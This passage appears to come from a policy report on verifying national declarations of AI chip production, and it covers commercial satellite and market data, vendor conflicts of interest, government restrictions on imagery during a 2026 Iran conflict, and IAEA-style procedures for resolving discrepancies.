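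A state can also block satellites' view of a site. After the 2025 bombing, Iran put new roofs over damaged buildings at Natanz and Isfahan, and analysts thought it was trying to hide work there, according to UNB's *Satellite images*.

### Choosing vendors

The inspectorate should buy estimates from several vendors, but only if the vendors use different evidence. For example, one vendor might forecast packaging capacity from equipment orders and another from substrate sales.

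The inspectorate would need access to a vendor's method to find out what evidence the vendor uses. Vendors will resist, because their methods and contacts are what they sell. A workable compromise would let two or three of the inspectorate's staff examine the calculations in confidence. The vendor could describe each source by type, such as "equipment maker", without naming it. The contract should also require the vendor to report any later revision and the reason for it.

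The inspectorate could test vendors before signing long contracts. Each vendor would submit a sealed estimate of a figure that a company was due to publish, such as Cambricon's yearly production. Vendors would submit their estimates before publication, so they could not adjust their models to fit the published figure. The inspectorate would open the estimates afterward.

Rights to share the data matter as much as accuracy. A normal subscription covers the buyer's own staff, but the inspectorate would have to show its evidence to member states, including the one under suspicion. The American satellite company Vantor points out in *When Events Can Be Seen from Space* (2026) that governments can share commercial images widely with allies because the images are unclassified, but a licence can still forbid sharing. The inspectorate should therefore negotiate the right to show specific images and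 figures in a dispute, even if it cannot pass on the whole dataset.

Many of these vendors also sell to chipmakers. A research firm that earns much of its income from TSMC or Nvidia might hesitate to publish an estimate that could harm that customer. It might also tell a chipmaker which plant the inspectorate was asking about. Vendors should have to disclose their largest customers in the chip industry. The inspectorate could hide which plants it suspects by ordering the same data for every known plant on a fixed schedule.

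The inspectorate would also need to be careful about who funds it. The IAEA is exploring a fund through which private companies could support innovation in safeguards. For a chip inspectorate, gifts from chipmakers or their suppliers would create a conflict of interest.

### When a government restricts a vendor

Satellite companies' response to the war with Iran in 2026 shows how quickly buyers can lose access to commercial data. In early March, Planet Labs delayed the release of new images of the Gulf by four days. It soon extended the delay to 14 days and expanded the area to include all of Iran. Vantor limited who could order new images or buy old ones of parts of the Middle East. Both companies said no government had ordered these restrictions, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war*. Both had contracts with the US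 government, according to CBS News' *Satellite companies curb access to Mideast imagery* (2026).

In April, Planet went further and indefinitely withheld images of Iran and the surrounding conflict region, this time at the request of the US government. The restriction covered images going back to 9 March, according to the Space.com article *'It probably will start a precedent'*. Bill Greer, a former analyst at Maxar (now Vantor), argued in the BBC's *Concerns after satellite provider restricts Iran images following US pressure* that when a company's largest customer also regulates it, "the line between voluntary and involuntary gets very thin".

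Planet restored access by July, according to SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026). But *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026) cites a New York Times report from November that the Trump administration was again pressing companies to withhold sharp images of conflict zones.

Buying from European companies would reduce the risk but not remove it. In July, the European Union delayed its own public satellite data for part of the Sea of Oman by 24 hours, also at the request of the United States, according to Geoawesome's *The EU Put a 24-Hour Delay on Copernicus Data* (2026).

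Short delays would hardly affect checks of a yearly declaration, since a plant takes many months to build. An indefinite restriction would be a serious problem, and a crisis over Taiwan could easily lead to one. The region with the most important chip plants might then disappear from the catalogues when other states most wanted to know what those plants were doing.

The inspectorate could partly protect itself by downloading every image it might need, since a vendor can remove even old images from its online catalogue. It should also hold contracts with vendors in several jurisdictions. The agreement could forbid states from restricting sales to the inspectorate or punishing vendors for making them. This would cover US government requests to satellite companies as well as measures like China's ban on dealings with TechInsights. A state might still break this promise in a war, but the other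 parties would at least know it had.

### From a discrepancy to a conclusion

Suppose a state declares 6 million AI chips for a year and the inspectorate estimates 8 million. If the estimate has a standard error of 10 per cent, the alarm level is about 1.3 million chips, and the gap of 2 million exceeds it.

A second team that has not seen the declaration should repeat the calculation. It should then check whether the declared and estimated figures both count packages, cover the same year and use the same definition of an AI chip. If it finds that an assumed price was too low and reduces the estimate to 7.8 million, the gap is still 1.8 million. At this stage the evidence is almost entirely bought data, which is enough to justify a question but not a public accusation.

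The inspectorate would have to ask the state to explain any inconsistency, and show it enough of the estimate to respond. The IAEA's Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access and was in force with 144 states by mid-2025, is a useful precedent. Under it, the IAEA may not draw a conclusion about an inconsistency until the state has had a chance to clarify it. The IAEA normally has to offer that chance before asking for access, unless the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit. A chip agreement would need the same exception because chips are easy to move.

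Suppose the state replies that it sent dies for 500,000 of the chips abroad for packaging, and that another country declared them.

**Request records.** The inspectorate would ask both countries for shipping papers and the foreign packaging company for its receipts. If these confirmed only 300,000 chips, the gap would be 1.5 million. Inspectors would use bought data to decide which records to request. For example, if memory sales suggested that the plant had received too many stacks, they could ask for records of its memory purchases. These requests would have to be binding, unlike those in the American survey of 2021.

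Inspectors could compare the plant's test logs with its stock, its scrap and the serial numbers of chips in data centres. If the logs showed that 7.1 million chips had passed their tests, the inspectorate could report that 1.1 million of them were undeclared. That finding would be based on the plant's own records, so it would be valid even if the original estimate was wrong by several hundred thousand chips.

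If the logs instead supported the declaration, the inspectorate should not drop the estimate, because the logs could be false or the missing chips could have come from another plant. But the inspectorate would need new evidence, such as an unregistered chip, before taking the case further.

A state may also refuse to cooperate, so the inspectorate needs a way to report that it cannot reach a conclusion. In January 2026, for example, the IAEA warned Iran that without information and access it would be unable to conclude that no declared nuclear material had been diverted. In its November report, the IAEA said it could not draw that conclusion, according to the text published by the Iranian news site Tabnak (2026). Tabnak correctly pointed out that this does not prove diversion.

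Governments can still act on such a report. The IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council in September 2026 (Weiss 2026, *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile after losing access*). But by November, nobody from the IAEA had seen the Isfahan enrichment plant, which Iran had declared 17 months earlier. To prevent a state from delaying for years, a chip agreement should set a deadline for each step, perhaps 30 days for an explanation and another 30 for records. If a state missed them, the international body would report that its declaration was unverified.

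### Objections to outside information

Some states have long distrusted the IAEA's use of information from outside its own inspections. In the early 2010s, as the IAEA extended its practice of evaluating each state as a whole, Russia argued that the method could be subjective and give too much weight to intelligence from other governments. Iran has said that documents other governments gave the IAEA were forged.

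The IAEA says in *Information collection and evaluation* that third-party information is a very small part of what it uses. It says it validates this information, compares it with other evidence and raises the matter with the state.

This answers only part of the objection. A single document can start an investigation, however small its share of the total, and the accused state cannot check how the IAEA validated it. A chip inspectorate would be more exposed to the same complaint, because bought data would make up a much larger share of its evidence. China could reasonably object to being judged on an estimate by an American research firm whose customers include Nvidia.

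One advantage of commercial data over intelligence is that a state can often buy the same images or reports and check them. The inspectorate could build on this advantage by publishing its calculation methods and letting the state submit its own estimate. It could also use a figure in a formal finding only if the state had seen the evidence behind it. Some vendors would lose business under that rule because they could not reveal enough about their sources, but inspectors could still use their figures to decide where to look.
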